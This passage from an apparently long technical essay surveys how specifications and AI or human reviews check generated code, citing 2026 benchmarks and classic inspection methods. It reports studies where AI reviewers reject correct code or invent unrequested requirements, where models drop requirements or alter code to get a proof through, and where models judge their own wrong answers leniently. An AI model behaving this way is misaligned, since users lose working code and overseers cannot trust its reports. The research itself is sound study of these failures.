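Agarwal and colleagues call a specification "sound" if it isn't weak and "complete" if it isn't over-strict, the reverse of Lahiri's usage. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification "complete" if it isn't weak and "correct" if it isn't over-strict.

Preconditions need extra care because mistakes in them affect a proof differently from mistakes in postconditions. An over-strict postcondition makes a correct program fail verification, but a precondition that forbids valid inputs makes verification easier, because the program may do anything on the excluded inputs. Wrong programs can therefore pass such a specification, even though it is over-strict by the definition above. A precondition that allows invalid inputs makes verification harder, because the program must also handle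 inputs it should never receive.

### Trying a postcondition on right and wrong outputs

A reviewer can test a postcondition without having a program. For the largest-number request, the postcondition looks like this as a Python function:

```
def acceptable(numbers, result):
    return result in numbers and all(n <= result for n in numbers)
```

The function returns `True` if the result is in the list and no number is larger. The following table compares it with three simpler postconditions on five cases:

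| Proposed result | Right or wrong | Not negative | In the list | No number larger | In the list and no number larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for [5, 3, 7] | Right | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5 for [5, 3, 7] | Wrong | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 8 for [5, 3, 7] | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| -2 for [-4, -2] | Right | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
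| 0 for [-4, -2] | Wrong | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

Only the full postcondition accepts both right results and rejects every wrong one. The wrong results matter most here, because "in the list" and "no number larger" also accept both right results, as would a postcondition that is always true.

When the list is empty, the function returns `False` for every result, including the 0 that a shop with no sales might want.

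Researchers who test thousands of specifications need software to generate wrong outputs. Misu and colleagues do this by altering the correct output. If it is a whole number, they add or subtract 1 or 2, or replace it with 0. For the list [50, 3, 100], the correct output of 100 becomes 99, 101, 98, 102 or 0. The postcondition "in the list" rejects all five and gets a perfect score, although it would accept 3 or 50, which a faulty program is much more likely to return. For example, a program that stops after the first number would return 50. Lahiri therefore wants altered outputs to resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make.

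Automatic tests can still find faults that experts overlook. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it accepts an empty result even when the lists share elements. The fix was to also require every shared element to appear in the result. In the full collection, the tests exposed three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that people had missed.

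### Wrong answers from programming contests

Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, has a large supply of realistic mistakes. After a contestant's program passes the official tests, other contestants can "hack" it by submitting an input designed to break it. If the input is valid and the program gets it wrong, a good postcondition should reject the program's output. If the site rules the input invalid, a good precondition should reject it too.

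Agarwal and colleagues used these hacks to build 581 tasks. In each, an AI agent translates a contest problem into a specification for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. They illustrate the possible faults with a simple problem, which is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return -1 if it isn't there:

| Fault in the specification | Case that exposes it |
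|---|---|
| The precondition requires every number to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| The precondition doesn't require the list to be sorted | It accepts [3, 2, 3] |
| The postcondition doesn't allow -1 | It rejects -1 for a search for 24 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| The postcondition allows any position of the number | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

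Specifications for Verus are logical statements, which a computer can't always run. The grading software first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a given case. If neither can be proved, the software compiles the specification into an ordinary Rust function and runs it. A specification counts as correct only if it gives the right result on every test, with about 230 tests per problem on average. The agents could see three of them, all examples of correct behaviour.

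| Model | Specifications that accept every right case | Specifications that also reject every wrong case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs to the tests cut GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 77% to 58%. Without these cases, the model would have seemed nearly as good as Gemini. Some of the drop comes from preconditions that allow invalid inputs, which makes a proof harder but doesn't let a wrong program pass. Accepting wrong outputs is more dangerous, and it was also common. On average, the model's specifications rejected only 77% of them.

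A model that can solve a problem can't necessarily specify it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a faulty specification. The comparison slightly favors the programs, because a contest program receives only valid inputs, while a specification must state which inputs are valid and fails if it omits a single limit. Python is also far more common than Verus in training data.

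Asking the model to check its own specifications was a poor substitute for running them. As a judge, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 49 of 191 faulty specifications (26%), each of which had failed at least one concrete test.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a specification is faithful, even though the tests are unusually good. Contest problems have precise statements, and thousands of people have an incentive to find their edge cases. Few companies could assemble similar tests for ordinary business software such as payroll.

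### Proving what should follow

Tests of a specification cover only finitely many cases. A reviewer can cover more by choosing a property that should follow from the specification and trying to prove it with a verifier. For example, if every number in a list is negative, the largest should be negative too. The full largest-number postcondition implies this because it requires the result to be in the list, but "no number in the list is larger than the result" doesn't imply it on its own, because it allows 0. A single proof covers every list of negative numbers, but the reviewer has to think of checking them.

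A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the fact may be true even if the prover didn't find a proof. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can distort a measurement. The researchers asked six models to write specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. A language model then tried to prove that each specification accepted outputs known to be right, an average of 756 per problem. To get wrong outputs, the researchers altered the reference programs and recorded ten wrong answers per problem.

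Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, writing specifications that passed every stage for 28% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 1.2%. But only 30% of the specifications that experts had written and reviewed passed the test for right outputs. Most of those failures probably reflect the prover's limits, so Gemini's 28% doesn't mean that the other 72% of its specifications were wrong. Some were certainly unusable, since 22% did not compile.

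Every specification that accepted all the right outputs also rejected all the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such specifications are usually precise enough, at least for simple programs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a language model first predicted whether a specification would accept a wrong output, and tried to prove this only if it predicted acceptance. If the model wrongly predicted that a weak specification would reject the output, nothing else in the procedure would have caught the mistake.

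Specifications that a computer can run avoid much of this trouble. Rocq can execute recursive functions, and when Yang and colleagues rewrote the expert specifications without them, proofs succeeded less often and the specifications became longer and harder to read.

### Impossible conditions and altered programs

A vacuity check can expose a precondition that no input meets, such as one requiring a list to be both empty and non-empty. A reviewer adds the postcondition `false`, which no result can satisfy, and runs the verifier again. The proof should now fail. If it still succeeds, the precondition rules out every input, and the original proof established nothing about how the code behaves.

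The check takes one extra line, but it detects only this kind of vacuity. A specification whose postcondition is `true` still passes the check, because the verifier correctly fails to prove the added `false`. To catch that fault, the reviewer can replace the program with one that returns an arbitrary value. If the verifier accepts the replacement, the postcondition doesn't constrain the result.

*KAPILOT* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) builds a vacuity check into a system that writes memory-safety specifications for Rust. The system gives the model a function's documentation but not its code, so that errors in the code don't end up in the specification. It also has a language model check the specification against the documented requirements. Two of the researchers compared the results for 54 functions with specifications written by experts. With GPT-5, 48 specifications passed verification,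 but both researchers judged 16 of them bad, usually because the precondition was stricter or the postcondition weaker than the expert's. A specification can therefore omit something important even when it is not vacuous.

Mutation testing alters the program instead, to check whether the specification rejects the altered version. Changing `>` to `<` in the largest-number program makes it return the smallest number. The full postcondition rejects that version, but "in the list" alone accepts it. Changing `>` to `>=` doesn't affect the result, so no specification should reject that version. Software that generates thousands of alterations can't always determine which ones change the result.

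A single mutation score also does little to show how to repair a specification. Misu and colleagues discuss a specification for a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The precondition wrongly excludes characters such as "+". The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital, so it would accept "Q" for "b". The specification detected 36% of the altered programs. Correcting the precondition raised the score only to 39%, and even a postcondition that described every case exactly reached only 94%.

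Some detections had nothing to do with the specification. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27% of detections came from a postcondition rejecting the altered program. In the rest, the verifier ran out of time or failed to prove something else about the altered code. Even so, in that sample the mutation scores matched people's ratings better than the scores Misu and colleagues designed to replace them. Mutation seems reasonable for ranking specifications, though it is poor at showing what is wrong with one.

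### What 14,936 verified specifications contained

*Spec-Harness* scores the precondition and the postcondition separately, with separate scores for accepting correct cases and rejecting incorrect ones. To score a case, it fixes the input and output and uses a verifier to attempt two proofs, one that the specification accepts the case and one that it rejects the case. The case counts only if one of the proofs succeeds, so the verifier's failure to find a proof is not treated as a fault in the specification.

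Misu and colleagues tested specifications for short Java methods against right and wrong outputs. Six language models and two older tools had written the specifications, and a verifier had accepted them all. Of the 14,936 specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in another group the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

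Ranking the tools by verifier acceptance rate would have been misleading. Houdini, which predates language models, had the highest rates, 94% and 67% on the two benchmarks. But in 91% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input tested. Houdini starts with many candidate conditions and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier assumes preconditions are true, so it never disproves them, and contradictory ones accumulate. A simple vacuity check would probably have exposed most of these specifications.

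Two doctoral students also rated 100 of the specifications. The combined postcondition score agreed with their overall judgement in 67 cases. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that rejected valid inputs. The combined score does not account for this error, so a reviewer needs all four scores.

The scores are more useful as feedback. When OpenAI's Codex agent could see them, the share of tasks for which it wrote a verified specification with good postcondition scores rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on the other. The researchers measured this on test cases the agent had never seen. Anthropic's Claude Code improved less, from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, and the second gain could be due to chance. The share of its specifications that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74% and from 68% to 45%, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove. Judged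 by that share alone, the feedback would have seemed to make Claude Code's specifications worse.

All these scores depend on the existing program, because *Spec-Harness* takes that program's outputs as correct. This is reasonable for benchmarks whose programs are known to work, but for newly generated code, a specification that accurately described the code's bugs would score well.

### Comparing the specification with the request

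*From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the specification with the original request instead. Its system, VeriGen-C, writes a C program together with its specification and revises both until a verifier accepts them. A language model then divides the request into separate requirements and looks for the part of the specification that covers each one. Fixed rules turn the model's findings into a verdict, rejecting a specification that covers only matters such as memory safety, contradicts the request, or is too unclear to match with it.

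| Benchmark | Tasks | Programs proved | Specifications accepted as matching the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 164 | 95 | 73 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 201 | 142 | 118 |
| FM-Bench | 70 | 61 | 56 |

In total, the check rejected 51 of the 298 proved programs (17%). The results depended heavily on the model's instructions. Without detailed guidance on writing code and specifications that suit the verifier, the model still produced 104 proved programs for LiveCodeBench Lite, but the check rejected 54 of them. The model had often reached a proof by leaving out what the program was supposed to do.

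The standard for acceptance is low, since the check accepts a "slice", which covers at least one branch or direction of the required behaviour. "The result is in the list" might well count as a slice of the largest-number request, even though a program that returns the smallest number would also satisfy it. The 247 accepted specifications therefore have some relevant content but aren't necessarily faithful.

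One expert read all 298 specifications without seeing the automatic check's verdicts, and made the same decision to accept or reject as the check on 290 of them. In four of the eight disagreements, the check had accepted a specification that contradicted the request. In the other four, it had rejected an acceptable slice. This is good agreement, but with a single reader it is hard to know how often another expert would have decided differently.

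### Asking the user with examples

Most users can't read a formal postcondition, but they can usually say whether a particular answer is right. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues developed, makes use of this. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs for the request, along with possible tests.
2. The system looks for inputs on which the candidates give different answers.
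3. It shows the user one such input with a proposed answer, and the user replies "yes", "no" or "undefined".
4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the reply and repeats the process with those that remain.

If a user asks for a program to "Find the shared elements from two lists", the system might show the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the proposed answer [2, 2]. Replying "no" means that the result should not contain repeats. The user has then settled a point that the request left open, without reading any code or logic. The approved examples can also serve as regression tests.

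In a small study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of generated programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and reported less mental effort. The study used benchmark problems, where a few examples can cover most of the important behavior.

The system asks only about inputs on which the candidate programs disagree. Suppose some candidates for the largest-number request start `best` at 0 and others start it at the first number. They disagree on [-4, -2] and on the empty list, so the system could ask about both. But if every candidate starts at the first number, they all behave the same way on an empty list, and the system never asks about it. For the same reason, the questions don't reveal a misunderstanding that all the candidates share.

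Another approach is to make the specification itself readable. Councilman and colleagues designed a formal language for Ansible, a system for setting up remote computers, that resembles ordinary English. The user confirms a short statement in this language, and a verifier compares the generated code with it. On 21 tasks, the verifier confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure how well the verifier compares code with a statement, not how reliably users notice that a statement is wrong.

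This approach suits a narrow field such as Ansible, where the language can have a word for each common operation. It also helps with errors that a user is unlikely to find in the code. One generated program was meant to change a setting called `key` but searched for any line beginning with those letters, so it could also overwrite a setting called `keys`.

### Lahiri's case for intent formalization

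Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for the automatic translation of what a user wants into specifications that software can check. The argument for making it a research priority is that people increasingly accept generated code without reading it, so the specification may be the only place where they still state what they want. Verifiers have improved over decades but still need a specification to check code against, and language models can now draft one.

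A specification can be useful without being complete. It can be a few tests for the points where the request is ambiguous, a condition that the program checks as it runs, or a full specification for a proof. The most detailed specifications are written in specialised languages, and software can generate the code from them. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real faults in Defects4J, and that a system called 3DGen produced verified programs for reading 20 network data formats from their written standards. Lahiri and colleagues did much of this work themselves, and most of the evidence comes from benchmark problems.

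The comparison is difficult mainly because only the user can say whether a specification is right. If two people ask a system to remove duplicates but mean different things by it, a procedure that sees only the request must approve the same specification for both. The procedure will be wrong for one of them, however capable it is. VeriGen-C's check has this limit. A procedure can distinguish the two users only if it has something besides the request, such as an example of the right output, a trusted program to compare with, or an answer from the user.

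Each of these sources takes effort to use, and Lahiri lists the choice of which questions to ask as an open problem. Running many candidate programs to find disagreements takes little computation for a short function but a lot for a large system. Lahiri also points out that most programming consists of changing existing software. When a user asks to "add caching", the intent includes all the present behaviour that the user wants to keep but didn't think to mention. Some of the present behaviour may itself be a mistake.

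## Can an AI system carry out the semantic review?

Asking users what they meant takes their time, and people cannot read code as fast as AI systems write it. One answer is to have an AI system do the review too. Such a review costs a few dollars per change, takes minutes and gets better with each generation of models. The main objection is that the reviewing system may misunderstand the request in the same way as the system that wrote the code.

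### How many known bugs do AI reviewers find?

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, a benchmark built from 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that a person later confirmed. The AI reviewer sees the change, its description and the rest of the project, but nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three language models decide whether any of the first five describes the known bug.

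People had caught half of these bugs while reviewing the change. The other half came to light only after the project had merged it.

| Reviewing model | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that surfaced after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

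The best result, averaged over both halves, rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average and took just under ten minutes. Together, the original human reviewers and Opus 5 caught 82.1% of the bugs. The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it can't measure how many errors people and AI both overlook.

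Other benchmarks give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced SWE-bench bugs to the changes that introduced them, and the best of nine reviewing systems found about a third. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports about 40% for four tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Much of the difference seems to come from the choice of models and bugs. GPT-5 mini found 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2 and 33.4% of the CRBugBench bugs that surfaced after merging.

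Detection fell by as much as 25.5% when Yang and colleagues tested four of the strongest models on 800 changes from two very large private company repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowing the project, looking at other files or running a test.

The reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%.

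These benchmarks provide less information about false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and Yang and colleagues did not check whether the findings that did not identify the known bug were correct. Pereira and colleagues had language models judge which comments were useful. The models rated 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team could not have learned from the comments alone how many bugs the tool missed.

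Neither CRBugBench nor CR-Bench-v2 selected changes for being AI-written, and most of the SWE-bench bugs predate coding agents. The detection rates therefore mainly measure how well models find other authors' mistakes. Models may be worse at finding their own mistakes.

### Errors that the maker and the reviewer share

Suppose an AI system gets 20% of its tasks wrong. If an independent reviewer misses 20% of those errors, then 4% of all tasks end up with an undetected error. But if the reviewer misreads requests in the same way as the system, it might miss 70% of the errors, and 14% of all tasks would have an undetected error.

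Adding more reviewers helps much less in the second case. Of 1,000 tasks, 200 are wrong. Suppose 125 of these errors come from misreadings that every reviewer shares, and each reviewer independently misses a fifth of the other 75. The first reviewer then misses 125 + 15 = 140 errors, which is the 70% above. The table shows what happens when more reviewers check the same work:

| Number of reviewers | Errors left if reviewers are independent | Errors left if they share the misreadings |
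|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 140 |
| 2 | 8 | 128 |
| 3 | About 2 | About 126 |

Adding more reviewers of this kind does not remove the 125 shared errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) develops the general mathematics and calls this limit a "blind-spot ceiling". It also cites Tsui's study of 14 open models, in which 64.5% of the models' own errors survived self-checking on average. The models caught the same errors when they came from an outside source, so they did not simply lack the knowledge to recognise them.

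Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the output. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 with 27 versions that programmers at two universities had written separately from one specification. When they ran each version on a million tests, the individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, which shows that programmers who work separately can still make mistakes in the same difficult places.

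Besides a specification, language models share much of their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially if the models come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Song (2026) notes in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. More accurate models may therefore catch more errors overall but be less useful as checks on one another.

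*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides more direct evidence about self-review. Six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, including some of their own. They judged each answer in a fresh session, without being told where it came from. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The experiment did not involve code, but it suggests that starting a new session isn't enough to make a model an independent reviewer of its own work.

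### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Generated tests can also share the code's errors. For example, a model that misreads a request to remove duplicates may write a test that expects the same wrong list its program returns.

It is less clear how often this happens. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that models' programming errors vary much less than people's, and that tests made with language models often missed the bugs in code written by people. The researchers also took generated solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode, another collection of programming problems with its own tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard ones.

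This shows that tests can be too narrow, but not that they repeat the misunderstanding of the model that wrote the code. The model-written tests seemed to catch errors in models' code more often than errors in people's code. To measure shared misunderstandings, researchers would need to have one model write both the code and the tests, then compare its tests with ones written independently from the same request.

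### Rejecting correct code

AI reviewers also reject correct work. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave models a task description and a correct program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. On the short Python exercises of HumanEval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 78.0% of the programs, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.1% and GPT-4o 52.4%. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, GPT-4o accepted only 11.0%.

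Every program in that experiment was correct, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The follow-up, Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, therefore added a faulty version of each program. These are the HumanEval results, first for a plain yes-or-no question and then for a prompt that also required an explanation and a fix:

| Model | Correct code rejected: yes or no | Correct code rejected: explain and fix | Faulty code accepted: yes or no | Faulty code accepted: explain and fix |
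|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

The longer prompt made all five models miss fewer faults but reject more correct code. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews 100 programs, of which 80 are correct, and has to explain and fix any problems. At these rates, it would reject about 29 of the correct programs and nearly all of the 20 wrong ones. About 59% of its objections would then be mistaken, and an agent that acted on all of them would rewrite code that already worked.

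In nearly half of the false rejections, the model reported an error in the program's logic. In another 14%, it added a requirement that was not in the description. A real user might want some of those additions, such as a particular answer for an empty list, but a reviewer should raise them as questions.

The exact rates are unreliable, because the follow-up gives both 36.0% and 46.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections with the same prompt on the same exercises. None of the five models is from 2026, and newer ones may be better calibrated. Reviewers can also accept faulty work. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications, and most of the answers that Aletheia's verifier accepted on the Erdős problems were flawed.

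### Would a different reviewer help?

Song compared several ways of making a reviewer more independent. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, including Python code, tutorials and presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the same model planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed the work, as did GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models:

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
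|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session, without the request | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4, with the request | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without the request | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the request | 24.9% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the request | 20.0% | 35.1% |

Some of the unmatched findings may have been real faults that nobody planted, so the last column isn't a true false-alarm rate.

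One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and that small difference could be due to chance. The gain may therefore have come from adding a stronger reviewer. The weaker Gemini Flash found fewer errors than Claude did on its own.

The study has other limitations. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, but the scoring software searched for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings. Song, the study's only author, also excluded one set of Claude reviews because their origin was uncertain. Finally, Claude planted the errors deliberately, so they may differ from the mistakes it would make by misunderstanding a request, which are the ones a different model is supposed to catch.

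Yang and colleagues found no advantage in mixing models. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the CRBugBench bugs on average. Combining three reviews by that model raised this to 60.8%, and combining reviews by three different models raised it to 59.8%, both at more than three times the cost. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings raised it to about 63% and cost slightly less than the ordinary review.

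### Hiding the maker's explanation

A reviewer can trust what the maker wrote about the code too much. In one CRBugBench task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the change's description and a code comment both stated what a condition was meant to do. The code didn't do it, but every model endorsed the condition. Yang and colleagues did not repeat the review without the description and comment, so it isn't certain that this text caused the mistake.

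Song's experiment offers only weak support for hiding the maker's conversation from the reviewer. Claude's overall score for finding errors without raising false alarms was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. The new session also withheld the user's request, so the comparison changed two things at once.

An AI reviewer should see the user's request but not the maker's explanation, so that it has to work out for itself what the code does. Without the request, it can still find contradictions and plain errors, but it can't tell, for example, which kind of duplicate removal the user wanted. In Song's experiment, however, withholding the request made almost no difference to GPT-5.4's results, perhaps because many of the planted errors were visible in the work itself.

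### Requiring a failing input

An AI reviewer can be asked to prove its objection by producing an input on which the program goes wrong, which rules out vague claims such as "the logic is flawed." For the program that starts `best` at 0, the list [-4, -2] is enough, because anyone can run the program on it and see a result that isn't in the list.

Jin and Chen tested a related safeguard. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, software runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and some generated ones. If the original passes and the fix changes nothing or breaks something, the software reverses the rejection. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval, this reduced false rejections from 46.0% to 8.7%, while the share of faulty programs accepted rose from 1.9% to 3.1%. This is the largest improvement from any of these remedies, but it depends on already having good tests, and new code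 often has none that anyone trusts.

Writing such tests is hard for AI systems. In *OmniCode*, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests from a bug report. The tests had to pass on the developers' fix and fail on several plausible wrong patches, many of them failed attempts by other models. They tried five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, and the best score in any programming language was 25.0%, by DeepSeek V3.1 on C++. A reviewer might succeed more often because it can read the patch it is trying to break.

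An AI system also has to run the code. The agents in CRBugBench spent only 8% of their steps running code. Claude Opus 5 ran code more than the GPT models did, which exposed some bugs that the others missed. In one case, it tried a video downloader on nine archived web pages and found that the new code worked on only two.

A reviewer can still report a failing input because of a misunderstanding, for example that the repaired largest-number program crashes on an empty list. The user can resolve the misunderstanding without reading the code, as with TiCoder's examples. But the rule doesn't help catch errors that the reviewer never suspects.

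### A specification from outside the model

Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that AI review is circular if the reviewer has only the code to go on, because it then checks the code against itself. The proposed remedy is to write executable specifications first. These are short scenarios that software can run, such as "for a jet aircraft, the reserve fuel must last 30 minutes". Automatic checks would enforce them, and AI reviewers would concentrate on matters such as the program's overall structure. The argument consists of three hypotheses, only one of which Zietsman has tested:

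| Hypothesis | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI systems with similar training repeat one another's errors instead of correcting them | Three small experiments with planted bugs |
| Executable specifications turn a problem that people understand only in hindsight into one that experts can analyse in advance | No test, and no review by specialists in the management framework it draws on |
| The defects that specifications can't catch form a limited, well-defined group, which is the proper job of AI review | No test |

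Each experiment used five Python functions, each with one planted bug, and each reviewer saw each function five times. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, and Claude caught all of them every time. In the second, the code broke professional conventions. Claude always caught three of these bugs and caught a fourth in four runs out of five, but it never caught the fifth, which was the wrong method for estimating interest rates between known values.

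The third experiment used four reviewing tools. One function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini flagged the error in every run, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that the swapped values were the official rule. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and no tool detected this in 20 runs in total. The executable scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, which was almost guaranteed because Zietsman had written them to expose those particular bugs.

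These results support the practical advice better than they support the first hypothesis. The bugs were planted, so the experiments don't show whether Claude overlooks mistakes it would make itself. They do show that a reviewer can't enforce a rule it doesn't know. Using a different model solved this for the fuel rule but not the medical one. A written rule would have supplied the missing knowledge in both cases.

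The rule may help even if it isn't executable. Zietsman first tried the second experiment with function descriptions that stated the conventions, but had to remove them because the reviewer could just check the code against them. However, a model still has to apply a rule written in ordinary language correctly, whereas an executable scenario gives the same result every time. Jin and Chen found that models often reject correct code even when given the requirement.

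That verdict is only as reliable as the scenario. AI tools can draft scenarios quickly, and Zietsman cites a trial at BMW in which developers reported saving up to a day per feature. But if the model that wrote the fuel program also drafts its scenarios, it may swap the two reserves in the scenarios too, and the program will pass, so somebody who knows the fuel rule has to check the number in the scenario.

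## How can people review generated work, and how much do they catch?

Reviewers need a method for checking a fuel rule, a specification or a program against its purpose, because those who just read from top to bottom tend to agree with what is already there. Engineers have used more demanding procedures since the 1970s, and these also suit generated work.

### Inspections and reading roles

Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described formal inspection in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). About four people take part, usually a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. They study the material alone and then meet, and one paraphrases it piece by piece while the others look for errors. The author makes the repairs after the meeting, and the moderator checks them. Fagan's teams inspected the design before coding and the code before testing.

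Inspections found 82% of the errors discovered during development of a program of about 4,400 statements at the insurer Aetna. In another comparison, inspected code later turned out to have 38% fewer errors than code reviewed in less formal walkthroughs. These figures come from the method's inventor and a handful of projects, and they cover only errors that somebody eventually found. Inspection is also slow, at about 150 lines of code an hour.

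Perspective-based reading gives each reader a role and something to produce. With a requirements document, someone reading as a tester writes test cases, someone reading as a designer sketches a design, and someone reading as a user works through the tasks the system should support. A reader who can't finish the job has probably found a gap. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments with about 25 professional developers at NASA. Wherever the difference was statistically significant, the technique did better than the developers' usual way of reading. It helped more with documents written for the experiment than with NASA's own, possibly because the developers returned to their usual way of reading when the material was familiar.

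### A payment that must happen once

Suppose an online shop's order system sends a notification when an order is ready for payment, and a second program charges the customer's card. If the order system gets no confirmation, it sends the notification again. The shop asks an AI system for the second program and explains that a notification may arrive twice, but the customer must pay once. The AI system writes this program and test:

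```
processed = set()

def handle(note):
    if note.id in processed:
        return
    cards.charge(note.customer, note.amount, retries=3)
    processed.add(note.id)

def test_charges_the_customer():
    handle(Notification(id="n1", order="A17", customer="Ana", amount=40))
    assert cards.charges == [("Ana", 40)]
```

The program keeps a set of notification ids it has dealt with and skips any id already in the set. If the card company doesn't answer, `retries=3` makes the program try up to three more times. In the test, `cards` is a stand-in that records charges without moving money. The test passes, and the program handles a single delivery correctly.

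Before reading any of this, the reviewer restates the requirement, for example as "However many notifications arrive for an order, and whenever they arrive, the customer pays for that order exactly once." The reviewer does this first because someone who starts with the code may restate the requirement as "skip any id that has been seen before", which is what the code already does. Restating the requirement also prompts the reviewer to ask the shop whether a second notification should trigger another attempt if the card company declined the first.

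Next the reviewer lists what has to be true for the program to work:

- Both copies of a notification have the same id. If the order system gives each copy a new one, the program will never recognise a repeat.
- The program finishes with the first copy before it starts on the second.
- The program keeps running between the two copies. It holds `processed` in memory, so a restart empties the set.
- If the card company doesn't answer, it hasn't charged the card. Otherwise a retry charges the card again.

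Giving reviewers roles to read from helps with this list. A reviewer reading as the server's operator will think of restarts, which a programmer reading the logic may miss. The people to ask about the first assumption are those who run the order system.

The reviewer then traces each requirement to the part of the program that meets it and to a test, and traces each part back to a requirement:

| Requirement | Part of the program | Test |
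|---|---|---|
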